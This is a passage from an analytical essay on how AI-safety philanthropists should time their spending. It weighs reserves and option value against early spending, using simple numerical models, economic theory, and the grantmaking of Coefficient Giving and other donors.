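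Economists call those 4 units the quasi-option value. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) expresses it as the difference between the value of the news to an owner who has preserved the land and its value to one who has developed it. The news has no value to the second owner, who can no longer use it. A positive quasi-option value doesn't show that the funder should wait, because waiting also loses value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares it with the Dixit-Pindyck option value from investment theory. In the laboratory example, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 1 unit, because it subtracts the 3 units lost by waiting from the 4 units of quasi-option value.

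Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to factories and machines. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The rule doesn't take possible good news into account. If the laboratory's advantage in the favourable case were 900 units instead of 9, endowing it now would be worth 449 units on average, but waiting would be worth 450. In the favourable case, the funder gets the 900 units whether it commits now or waits, so the size of that gain can't affect the timing. Bernanke therefore regards a project's expected value as a poor guide to when to commit.

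His rule also limits the case for waiting, because uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon has no effect on the decision. A funder whose estimates of AI's arrival range over fifty years, but who expects to learn nothing in the next two, gains no option value by waiting those two years. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same point and adds that the size of the gain from delay is an empirical matter.

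New evidence also changes some beliefs more than others. Bernanke represents an investor's belief as an urn of white and black marbles. The fraction of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good outcome, and the investor adds a white marble after each good observation and a black one after each bad observation. With two white marbles out of four, one good observation raises the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. With twenty out of forty, the same observation raises it only to 51 percent. Bernanke shows that the investor with four marbles should put less into irreversible projects than the investor with forty, although both start with the same estimate. A foundation that formed its view of AI timelines last year is in a similar position to the investor with four marbles.

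How well this argument applies to safety funding depends partly on how irreversible the spending is. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A funder can let a one-year grant lapse, and researchers who lose one project can often move to another. A ten-year endowment is harder to reverse, which makes it closer to the built-up land in Arrow and Fisher's example.

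News may also depend on spending, whereas the case for waiting assumes that it arrives regardless. Attanasi and Montesano give the example of a country that suspects it has oil, where the deeper it drills, the more likely it is to find out. They also describe earlier work in which only development brings information, and in that setting some development in the first period is always best. Evidence about which safety methods work often comes only if someone pays for the experiments, unlike most evidence about AI arrival. Uncertainty about methods is therefore a weaker reason for holding money back than uncertainty about arrival dates.

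### A perfect signal in the three-period example

In the three-period example, suppose a signal at the end of period 1 reveals the arrival date with certainty. If AI arrives at the end of period 2, the planner spends all the remaining money m in that period, which yields √m of research. If AI arrives at the end of period 3, the planner splits m equally over the two remaining periods, which yields 2√(m/2), or 1.414√m. The two cases are equally likely, so the money left after period 1 is worth 1.207√m on average, compared with 1.118√m without the signal.

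In period 1 the planner therefore maximises

√x + 1.207√(1 − x)

and the best x is 1/(1 + 1.207²), or 40.7 percent of the budget. The best fixed schedule spends 44.4 percent. As Arrow and Fisher would predict, the prospect of news lowers early spending.

| Plan | First-period spending | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed schedule, ignoring the signal | 44.4% | 1.500 |
| Replanning after the signal | 44.4% | 1.566 |
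| Feedback policy, allowing for the signal in advance | 40.7% | 1.568 |
| Date known from the start | 50% or 33.3% | 1.573 |

The feedback policy gains 0.068 over the fixed schedule, or 4.5 percent, which is most of what the planner could gain by knowing the date from the start. Reacting to the news accounts for 98 percent of this gain, and the extra reserve accounts for the rest. A replanner, who still spends 44.4 percent of the budget in period 1, already gets 1.566, and holding back another 3.7 percent of the budget adds only 0.001.

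The split is much the same under other assumptions. If arrival comes at the end of period 2 or period 10, the best fixed schedule spends 25 percent in period 1 and is worth 2.000. The feedback policy spends 20 percent and is worth 2.236, while replanning is worth 2.232. The extra reserve again contributes about 2 percent of the gain. With an exponent of 0.6, the top of Cook's range, it contributes just under 3 percent.

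Graham-Tomasi's distinction between two measures helps explain this. One is the total value of the information, here 0.068. The other is a "shadow tax", the charge on first-period spending that would lead a planner who ignores the news to spend the right amount. In the three-period example, this tax is 7.4 percent of the marginal return, which isn't negligible. But correcting the error is worth almost nothing, because a moderate change in spending near the best plan has very little effect on the payoff, as with the small changes in belief discussed earlier.

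When news is less likely to arrive, the case for holding a reserve weakens faster than the case for reacting to news. Attanasi and Montesano model news that arrives with some probability rather than for certain. If the signal in the three-period example arrives only half the time, the total gain falls by about half, to 0.033, but the part due to the extra reserve falls by three quarters.

The laboratory example gave the opposite result. There, a funder that followed the averages committed the whole endowment immediately and had nothing left to respond with, so the entire gain came from holding back. The schedule in the three-period example leaves 55.6 percent of the budget unspent after period 1 anyway, because returns diminish within each period. A deliberate reserve therefore matters most when the funder faces a large commitment that it can't divide or stop. A funder that pays for research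 in yearly portions already has most of what it needs to respond.

The effect could also go the other way. An owner who leaves land wild this year can still build next year, but a funder can't go back and pay for the research it skipped this year, and some of that research may be hard to rush later. Other assumptions about how early and late work combine can reverse the result.

### Nearsightedness about what to fund

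The strongest arguments for delay that are specific to AI safety concern what to fund more than when AI will arrive. In a 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute on when to work on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term prospects, Ord wrote that "we are nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that policy work had mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the same problems anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

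Ord offers the figure as a judgement and doesn't derive it from a model, but its effect on a schedule would be large. If research from period 1 of the three-period example counts only half as much as later research, the best first-period spending falls from 44.4 to 16.7 percent, even with no signal. If it counts a tenth as much, the best spending falls to 0.8 percent. By comparison, a perfect signal about the arrival date lowers first-period spending by only 3.7 percentage points.

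A funder who accepts Ord's argument can write this delay into a fixed schedule, because it expects to know more about the problem later in any case. But it can't specify in advance which projects should get the later money. So nearsightedness supports a schedule that starts slowly and leaves the choice of projects open, whether or not the total spent each year responds to news about when AI will arrive.

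Ord wanted people to act in the meantime, because he thought early work on finding a better direction, on training and on growth could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. He also thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of labour later. He included money and political influence among the flexible resources worth building up early, because people can use them for whatever proves important. He thought careers should move over the decades from movement building towards flexible resources, and then to specialist research.

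Ord gave his advice expecting most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. In the survey he used, the median expert put a 50 percent chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Those dates are now 14 and 24 years away, and researchers can test safety methods on the systems that worry them instead of guessing what such systems will look like. Both changes make nearsightedness less severe. At the end of the essay, Ord added Cotton-Barratt's argument that direct work is worth more if AI comes early, and said the effect could be large.

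### Growing the money

Money that a funder doesn't spend can also grow. In the podcast mentioned earlier, Forethought's Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investment returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times the original stake, because markets haven't priced in what AI will do. This supports their case for saving money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

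In the three-period example, the best first-period share falls from 44.4 to 25 percent if savings double every period, and to 2.8 percent if they grow tenfold. These results depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With Cook's exponent of 0.3 in place of the square root, tenfold growth lowers the first-period share only to 15.7 percent, because spending ten times as much in a period buys only about twice as much research.

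MacAskill and Davidson answer that organisations are hard to expand today because suitable people are scarce, but if AI systems can do the work, a funder could buy far more of it without hiring more people. Returns to a large budget would then diminish more slowly, and saving would look better. MacAskill discussed buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion again with his colleague Mia Taylor in another podcast, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). This plan requires a period in which AI labour is good enough to use, humans still control it, and the outcome isn't yet settled. A funder who expects no such period should treat the reserve as worthless after AI arrives.

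A fixed schedule can also include expected investment growth, as Cook and Corlouer's does. Growth becomes a reason for a feedback policy when returns are uncertain, especially if they are linked to when AI arrives. An investment in AI companies will probably do best if AI advances quickly, so the funder would have the most money when it has the least time to spend it.

### Money and people

A funder and a researcher with the same forecast may still do best to act at different times. An experienced alignment researcher can start a useful project this month, but a foundation with ten billion dollars would need much longer to turn that money into useful work. If AI comes within two years, there will probably be a shortage of people, and much of the foundation's money will achieve little.

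Later AI arrival gives the foundation time to seed organisations and increase its grants gradually. It also makes a gradual transition more likely, with a longer period in which funders can pay for work by AI systems under human control. On this argument, funders should give extra weight to scenarios in which AI automates its own development around 2035, while researchers and policymakers who can start useful work now should give more weight to earlier dates.

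Comparing scenarios this way requires estimating both how much someone can reduce the risk of an AI takeover in each scenario and how good the future would be without one. Suppose that a future without a takeover is worth 40 percent more if AI automates its own research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027, because governments have had longer to prepare. A person who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by 1.4 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. A specialist with good contacts at today's leading AI companies might well manage that, but a foundation whose grants take years to produce results probably couldn't. The funder would then multiply the good done in each scenario by that scenario's probability, so someone who thinks 2027 far more likely than 2035 might still favour the early case.

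This argument is weaker if governments and other donors are likely to have taken up the problem by 2035. It also doesn't justify doing nothing until the 2030s, since a foundation has to start making grants before it can gradually increase them.

### What funders have done

The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, has been speeding up its grantmaking. Called Open Philanthropy until 2025, it advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

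The post gives two main reasons for providing resources sooner. Many experts now expect transformative AI earlier than they did, and the author's own timelines have shortened. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use the donors' money when it comes. Since organisations need time to hire and plan, the post argues that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years, which is close to the opposite of the case for a reserve.

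Some of the new grants are large and long, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. By Bernanke's rule, these commitments most need checking against possible bad news. The post doesn't discuss that, though its author thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer to arrive. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for AI arriving within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. According to the post, Coefficient Giving's main constraint is staff time.

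A reserve, as the term is used here, is money that a funder deliberately keeps to spend after a signal. Not all unspent money is a reserve. A foundation may have unspent money because its staff can't assess grants any faster, even though it would spend more if it could.

The same preference for speed extends beyond AI. Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, a post about global health funding, that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster. Coefficient Giving's models for global health generally favour spreading funding evenly over time. If much more money is coming later, a donor can even out the total by giving more now, while the best opportunities are still cheap. Tuna said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, that she and Moskovitz were approaching the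 rate at which they would spend down their fortune.

Coefficient Giving has billions of dollars and full-time staff and could have waited, but it decided that the near-term benefits of spending were larger than the benefits of waiting. This doesn't prove that reserves are a mistake, because its pace partly reflects what its donors want, and shorter timelines would raise spending under almost any policy.

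MacAskill, by contrast, estimated in a draft that Forethought showed to a few other groups that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, that the figure should be 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly from August 2026, when the reply came out, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent a year and Manifund's is about 9 to 15 percent. The best constant rate in Cook's simulations, 4 to 6 percent, lies between them.

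### How a reserve can fail

The argument so far assumes that the reserve will still exist when the signal comes, and that its owner will still want to spend it on AI safety. One danger is value drift, a gradual change in what a donor or organisation cares about. A founder might lose interest in AI, or hand the money to trustees who prefer to fund hospitals. Ord raised a similar worry about movements, which may change their core values or collapse if they grow too fast.

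In the three-period example, if there is a 7.4 percent chance that the savings disappear or go to another cause before period 2, the best first-period spending returns to 44.4 percent, the same as with no signal and no risk. This matches the shadow tax, because each lowers the relative value of money in one of the periods. If the risk is above 7.4 percent, the planner should spend more in period 1 than under the original schedule, even though a perfect signal is coming.

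Investment losses are a more immediate danger. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed a 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, depends on AI. In the three-period example, a 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent of the savings after period 1 raises the best first-period spending from 40.7 to 43.5 percent, which cancels about three quarters of the signal's effect.

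A crash might do less harm than this suggests. If AI companies lose most of their value because progress has stalled, the funder will have less money but also more time. Another commenter on Chen's post wondered whether funding would matter much less in that world. But the companies could also crash for reasons that have little to do with how near AI is, such as a government takeover of one of them. The funder would then lose most of its reserve without gaining any time.

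Later donors can make a reserve unnecessary. Carol N expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than investments in AI, partly because many future donors who believe in rapid AI progress already hold those investments. Money that triples in value will buy a smaller share of the field's work if total funding grows tenfold. In the three-period example, suppose donors with the same goals arrive after period 1 with as much money as the planner started with. The planner should then spend 81 percent of the original budget in period 1, because the new donors' money can serve as the reserve. If they bring one and a half times as much, the planner should spend everything in period 1.

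This depends on the donors coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next $40 billion a year of funding to two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to Chen, but newly rich shareholders may take years to give, or may give to something else. Coefficient Giving calls the amount and timing unclear. A crash in AI shares that wiped out the new donors' fortunes would probably also damage an existing funder's savings if those were in AI companies.

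A reserve can also fail because its owner never decides that the evidence is clear enough. Tuna gave an example from outside AI in her Stanford interview. In 2019 she and her colleagues identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund, but they were slow to act, partly because they waited for more data and research. Lead permanently damages children's brains, and "those are years we can't get back", she said. The usual caution about irreversible decisions was misleading here because waiting led to the irreversible harm.

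Suppose the planner in the three-period example spends 40.7 percent in period 1 in the hope of a perfect signal, but the signal never comes. If the planner then returns to the original rule and spends 80 percent of the remainder in period 2, the expected payoff is 1.499, almost the same as the best fixed schedule's. If the planner instead spends nothing in period 2 and spends the reserve only in period 3, AI has an even chance of arriving before the reserve is spent, and the expected payoff is 1.023, about a third lower. A funder that sets money aside therefore loses very little if no news comes, provided it has chosen a date to spend the money anyway.

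## The case for spending early

Keeping money in reserve helps only if useful evidence arrives while the funder can still act on it. People who favour early spending doubt this will happen, because they think that clear evidence will come too late, that a funder can't expand quickly when it does come, and that a funder who waits will miss some lessons. Each argument can be right without the others, and they support different amounts of early spending.

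### Evidence that comes too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that nobody should wait for a fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about smoke. An alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

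Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be ambiguous, as smoke is ambiguous evidence of a fire. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside their fields knew even less than Wright and Fermi did. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

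He also suspected that people who wait for certainty are often waiting for others to join them. His test was to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed on a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not the cause of the discomfort. He recalled from his institute's early fundraising that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later.

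The argument makes one claim about evidence and another about agreement, and the second applies only partly to a funder. A government may need broad agreement before it acts, but a foundation with its own money needs only to change its own mind. People can change their minds a lot without an alarm. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five, within a five-year window. The Wright and Fermi cases are famous because both men were so wrong, so they can't show how often inventors misjudge a date. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that the people with the best evidence may be inside the leading project, where funders can't see it.

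Ord reaches a similar conclusion about waiting, but his argument doesn't rely on social pressure. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only the most hurried and least effective responses will be left.

The three-period example shows what follows if Yudkowsky is right. A perfect signal is worth 0.068 at the end of period 1 but nothing at the end of period 2, because by then either AI has arrived or the planner was going to spend everything left in period 3 anyway. With the later signal, the best first-period spending is 44.4 percent of the budget, the same as in the fixed schedule. Late evidence therefore removes the reason for a reserve, but it gives no reason to spend faster than a good schedule would. Yudkowsky's view alone doesn't justify spending nearly everything now.

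Ord still thinks some slower projects are worth funding. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. Adjusting for AI timelines therefore leaves the book with about 80 percent of its value, and a quicker project overtakes it only if it was worth at least 80 percent as much before that adjustment. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

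That guess depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's figures, given in the first section, give a 63 percent chance that AI will match top human experts by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. A project that matures then would keep only 37 percent of its value, and a larger number of quick projects would therefore beat it. Ord adds that safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work today and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

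A funder can spend early without betting that AI will arrive soon, because many of Ord's slow projects still have to start early. When Allan Dafoe first described AI governance to Ord about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A funder who had waited for proof that the field was needed would have had no practitioners to hire. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and preferred that people specialise in different horizons so that they don't all rely on the same timeline.

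### Capacity has to exist before the signal

Suppose a clear signal does come in time. The funder now wants to triple its spending, but the researchers it would hire are still in graduate school and the organisations that would manage them don't exist.

A ramp-up limit adds this problem to the three-period example. Suppose no period's spending may exceed the previous period's, and the same perfect signal comes at the end of period 1. If AI will arrive at the end of period 2, the planner would like to spend everything that is left, but can spend no more than x1. As long as x1 is below half the budget, the total research is then 2√x1, and some of the money goes to waste. If AI will arrive at the end of period 3, the planner splits the remainder equally, as before. For first-period spending between a third and a half of the budget, the average payoff is

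1.5√x1 + 0.707√(1 − x1)

which rises all the way to x1 = ½. Above one half the limit no longer matters, and the formula from the last section applies, √x1 + 1.207√(1 − x1), which falls over that range. The best first-period spending is therefore 50 percent. The prospect of the signal now raises early spending from 44.4 percent, where without the limit it lowered it to 40.7.

| Plan under the ramp-up limit | First-period spending | Payoff if arrival ends period 2 | Payoff if arrival ends period 3 | Average |
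|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed schedule, no signal | 44.4% | 1.333 | 1.667 | 1.500 |
| Reserve chosen as if there were no limit | 40.7% | 1.276 | 1.727 | 1.501 |
| Replanning after the signal | 44.4% | 1.333 | 1.721 | 1.527 |
| Feedback policy that allows for the limit | 50% | 1.414 | 1.707 | 1.561 |

The replanner gains 0.027 from the signal. Preparing for the signal adds 0.034, which is 55 percent of the total gain, compared with about 2 percent in the version without a limit. The planner who holds back the reserve recommended in the last section gains almost nothing from a perfect signal, because when AI turns out to be close, that planner has plenty of money but no way to spend it.

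Preparing also sacrifices very little if the signal never comes. A planner who spends half the budget in period 1 still gets 1.498 in that case, compared with 1.500 for the best fixed schedule. Spending half remains the best choice as long as the signal has at least a 13 percent chance of coming.

These results depend on how tight the limit is. If spending can grow by 25 percent from one period to the next, the best first-period spending is back at 44.4 percent. If it can grow by 46 percent or more, the limit has no effect and the case for a small reserve applies again. The same limit has a larger effect when the possible arrival dates are further apart. With arrival at the end of period 2 or period 10, a planner without a limit spends 20 percent in period 1 and jumps to 80 percent on learning that AI is close. If spending can't grow at all, the best first-period spending is 50 percent, double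 the fixed schedule's 25. In this example, the signal is a reason to spend more beforehand unless spending can at least triple between periods.

Real funders can increase their commitments quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 and were on track to nearly triple in 2026. This is evidence against a very strict limit on how fast spending can grow, but it is weaker than it seems because a three-year grant counts in full on the day a funder commits it, while the recipient may need a year to hire. Coefficient Giving had also been making grants in the area since 2015. The limit is probably tighter for the whole field than for any one funder, because a signal strong enough to persuade one foundation to spend more will persuade others too, and they will all try to hire the same few hundred people in the same few months.

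*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety communications, policy and field-building, makes the practical case for donors who will give quickly, take risks and back causes publicly. New researchers need time to learn the field before they do useful work, and an organisation may need years of good work before policymakers trust it. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. Large new foundations will at first choose among organisations that already exist, so the donors who fund new ones today will partly determine what billions of dollars can buy later.

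Some early opportunities are in politics, where money can't easily make up for lost time. A US donor can give a candidate only $7,000, so influence over campaigns depends on the number of donors. The people who first set the terms of a policy debate also have an advantage over those who join after positions have hardened.

The essay's author expects the new money to come slowly, noting that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying over what period. The essay treated Anthropic's stock-market listing as a distant prospect, but it has since happened. The advice doesn't change much either way, because organisations must be ready to use new money if it comes quickly and need existing donors to keep them going if it comes slowly. The author claims high confidence that donors should give earlier, but less confidence about how much earlier. People who build the field for a living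 also benefit when donors follow this advice, which is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

### What a certain warning does in Cook and Corlouer's model

Some of that evidence comes from Cook and Corlouer's model, which includes a fire alarm of the kind Yudkowsky thought funders would never have. The alarm always rings before AGI and is never false, and once it rings the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. In the short version, the funder then spends 10 percent of its money over six months. In the long version, it spends 20 percent over a year. The short alarm yields 36 percent more utility than no alarm, and the long one yields 56 percent more.

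In these runs, the best spending before the alarm goes up when the funder knows that it will ring, though one might expect the funder to save for it instead. Cook and Corlouer call this result perhaps unexpected and take it to show that funders should learn to recognise when AGI is close and have a plan for what follows. They don't explain why earlier spending rises.

The settings they chose suggest an explanation, though it is an interpretation and they did not test it. During the alarm, research grows at the rate

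y^0.05 · R^0.3

where y is the yearly rate of spending on research and R is the research already done. Halving the money available therefore lowers this rate by only 3 percent, while doubling the existing research raises it by 23 percent. For influence the exponent on money is 0.1, so halving the money costs 7 percent, and doubling existing influence again adds 23 percent. Before the alarm, existing research does nothing to make new research cheaper. The alarm thus creates a new reason to have done a lot of research and hardly any reason to have a lot of cash. The funder can also use only a small part of that cash before time runs out.

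This is another form of the ramp-up argument, because what late money achieves depends on what the funder has already built. Cook had reasons for assuming that late money would achieve so little. The most useful technical work might happen inside a few secure laboratories, where staff would have information and tools that outsiders lack. The companies might stop listening to outsiders, and people who think AGI is near might care less about being paid. He also listed reasons to think late money could achieve more. By then it would be clearer what AGI looks like, a funder could carry out a plan it had spent years refining, and some people would work harder or take safety more seriously.

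If money were as useful after the alarm as before it, the effect would probably reverse. In his later simulations, Cook assumed that spending had the same returns in both periods, and he expected that removing the alarm would raise the best spending rate. He doesn't report a run without the alarm, but his expectation fits the explanation above.

The direction of the result deserves more weight than its size. Part of the 36 percent comes from spending money that a funder without an alarm would still have held when AGI arrived. Another part comes from the boost that existing research gives to last-minute work. The figures also depend on the unit of money, the flaw described earlier. Cook guessed the six months by asking how far a less careful company might trail a leader that was holding back its own AGI for safety reasons. His 90 percent range ran from one month to two years.

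### Learning that someone has to pay for

So far, the funder has received evidence without paying for it. Control engineers call this passive learning, in which the planner uses whatever observations arrive. In active learning, the planner chooses some actions partly for what they will reveal. Each action then both steers the system and tests it, so engineers call the problem dual control. Replanning did badly in only one version of Bar-Shalom and Tse's problem, where the planner learned nothing about its controls because it never tried them.

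Suppose a funder has 10 million dollars and two possible methods for monitoring AI systems. One produces 3 units of safety per million and the other produces 1, but the funder can't tell which is which. Putting everything into either method yields 20 units on average. If a pilot project costing 1 million shows which method is better, the remaining 9 million yields 27 units. The funder should be willing to pay up to 3.3 million to learn this. Even a 1 million pilot that picks the right method only 75 percent of the time is worthwhile, because it yields 22.5 units on average. It breaks even at an accuracy of about 61 percent.

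Now suppose a university will publish the answer next year whether or not the funder pays. Waiting then yields 30 units, minus whatever the delay loses, and beats the pilot if that loss is less than a tenth of the value. Active learning is therefore a reason to spend early only on questions that nobody else will answer in time. Questions about safety methods meet this condition more often than questions about arrival dates.

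Businesses deciding when to adopt AI face a related choice, and Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models it. A firm can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait a period to see how good AI becomes. Its later profit depends on its own capability k multiplied by the quality of AI, M, less a one-off installation cost I. A pilot costs p and raises the firm's capability by ℓ. With a discount factor δ, the values of waiting and of running a pilot are

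W = δ·E[max(k·M − I, 0)]

P = −p + δ·E[max((k + ℓ)·M − I, 0)]

The firm can decline to install the system in either case, so neither payoff after the first period falls below zero. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the extra expected profit from being more capable, discounted to the present, exceeds the pilot's cost.

With Tewari's illustrative numbers, if the firm expects the quality of AI to rise from 1 to 1.8, a pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting 0.014. Installing a system at once is worth −0.098 if that system can absorb only a fifth of later progress, and 0.358 if it can absorb four-fifths. If the firm expects a rise only to 1.4, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting is better. More uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and pilots more valuable, so a firm can't choose between them on that basis alone.

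For a safety funder, capability would mean grantmakers who can judge a proposal, organisations that work well together, and methods tested on real systems. The analogy supports a middle course of making many small grants now and postponing the ten-year endowment. It also implies that the lessons from those grants must still apply after AI has changed. A test tied to the quirks of one model may be useless for understanding the next.

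The model lacks some features that matter for safety work. It has no deadline after which a pilot's lessons are useless. The firm in the model also knows beforehand how much it will learn from its pilot, so the pilot builds skill but leads to no discoveries. Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

People may learn grantmaking only by doing it. Carol N, replying to MacAskill for Manifund, argues that giving more now lets funders look back at what worked and adjust, which takes calendar time. She thinks few people have moved quickly from giving away small amounts to huge ones and done it well, and she calls MacKenzie Scott the classic example of someone who tried. MacAskill says in the Forethought podcast that his whole argument for waiting might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that have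 to come one after another, because no amount of AI labour could speed those up.

Ord gave Wiblin a reason to think some skills are like this. He compared a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate applying for a first job. Many copies of the system could pool their experience, but none could have experience of events that hadn't happened yet. He estimated that such a system would take between six months and twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If running a large foundation is one of the jobs that take longest to learn, a funder can't save its money for the intelligence explosion and then buy the judgement to spend it.

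### Selling AI shares to give now

These arguments came up in a debate over what AI-company shareholders should do with their stock. In 2025 some advocates of early giving urged shareholders who planned to eventually donate part of their stock to sell and give away most of that part immediately. They estimated that donors concerned with AI safety were worth tens of billions of dollars but were spending only hundreds of millions a year. Efforts to influence US policy received about $10 million a year, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation.

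They mainly argued that money spent later would be worth much less. They thought that if Anthropic's value rose fivefold again, several of its employees might set up their own counterparts to Open Philanthropy, and opponents of regulation with AI investments would also be richer. The benefits of early grants could also grow, since a successful organisation trains people who go on to train others. They also pointed to the link between high returns and early AI arrival described in the last section.

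The three-period example shows how strong that last point becomes when spending can't grow quickly. Suppose savings double if AI is coming early and don't grow at all if it is coming late, and the planner learns which after period 1. Without a ramp-up limit, this growth lowers the best first-period spending from 40.7 to 33.3 percent, because saving is more rewarding. With the strict limit, it raises the best first-period spending from 50 to 66.7 percent. The planner will be rich if AI is coming early, which is also when money is hardest to use, so it is worth building enough capacity beforehand to use it.

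People who preferred to wait replied, among other things, that donors will be wiser in a year. One participant gave an illustrative example in which a dollar given to a favourite project now might do as much good as $1.70 given to it next year. But a better project may turn up by then, so $1.40 that can go anywhere is perhaps worth as much as $1.70 that can go only to the old favourite. The donor should then wait if the shares will return more than 40 percent, rather than more than 70. Advocates of giving now answered that donors become wiser largely because somebody has spent money and watched what happened.

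Others doubted that a lack of money was the problem. They said the largest funders could already have been spending perhaps ten times as much, so whatever was holding them back might still be there in two years. Coefficient Giving's later growth suggests that much of the obstacle was temporary.

People also disagreed about how much the shares might earn. A reader of MichaelDickens's 2026 post suggested that if AI, robotics and chips make up about 3 percent of the world's capital today and will become most of it, owning those industries could return thirtyfold over a decade. Dickens answered that everyone can see which funds have done well, so prices probably already reflect the good news. Stocks that have done especially well for three to five years have, on average, then done worse than the market. His point was that a donor needs a reason to think other investors are still wrong, not that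 AI stocks were a bad investment.

Carol N replied to MacAskill that even tenfold growth may not be enough to justify waiting. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the field's philanthropic money. She expects new donors, who also hold AI shares, to bring in $100 billion a year. If the first donor waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion, the new donors' money will have grown tenfold too, and the first donor's share will be 1 percent. This argument treats a donor's impact as proportional to their share of total funding, which implies that returns diminish very fast. If returns diminish more slowly, waiting looks better.

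The two sides were closer than their headline percentages suggest. MacAskill separates ordinary giving from spending now that will let a donor give more, and give better, at the crucial time. He thinks the second kind will often look better than either ordinary giving or investing. Carol N thinks the two kinds of giving largely overlap, since most grants to young organisations also prepare them to use more money later. That leaves them disagreeing about how many such grants exist. MacAskill estimated good opportunities today at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Carol N replied that he had left out elections, one large category. The Forethought conversation also acknowledges that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

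People who kept their Anthropic shares in 2026 benefited. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, the company's staff could sell some of their stock in April, but kept so much that buyers couldn't get as much as they wanted. The company's valuation later reached $965 billion, about two and a half times the $380 billion at which it had sold equity earlier in the year.

Whether holding also did more good depends on how much the value of an extra dollar to the field fell in the meantime. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments, a rough stand-in for the whole field, were on track to grow at least 2.8 times from 2025 to 2026. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, someone whose money grew 2.5 times did about 10 percent less good by holding than by giving earlier. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, and holding did about 20 percent more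 good. Neither figure includes the growth of organisations funded early or the risk that the shares would fall. *Most donors get risk wrong* recommends that large donors take more risk with their grants and less with their wealth, even though holding had just paid off.

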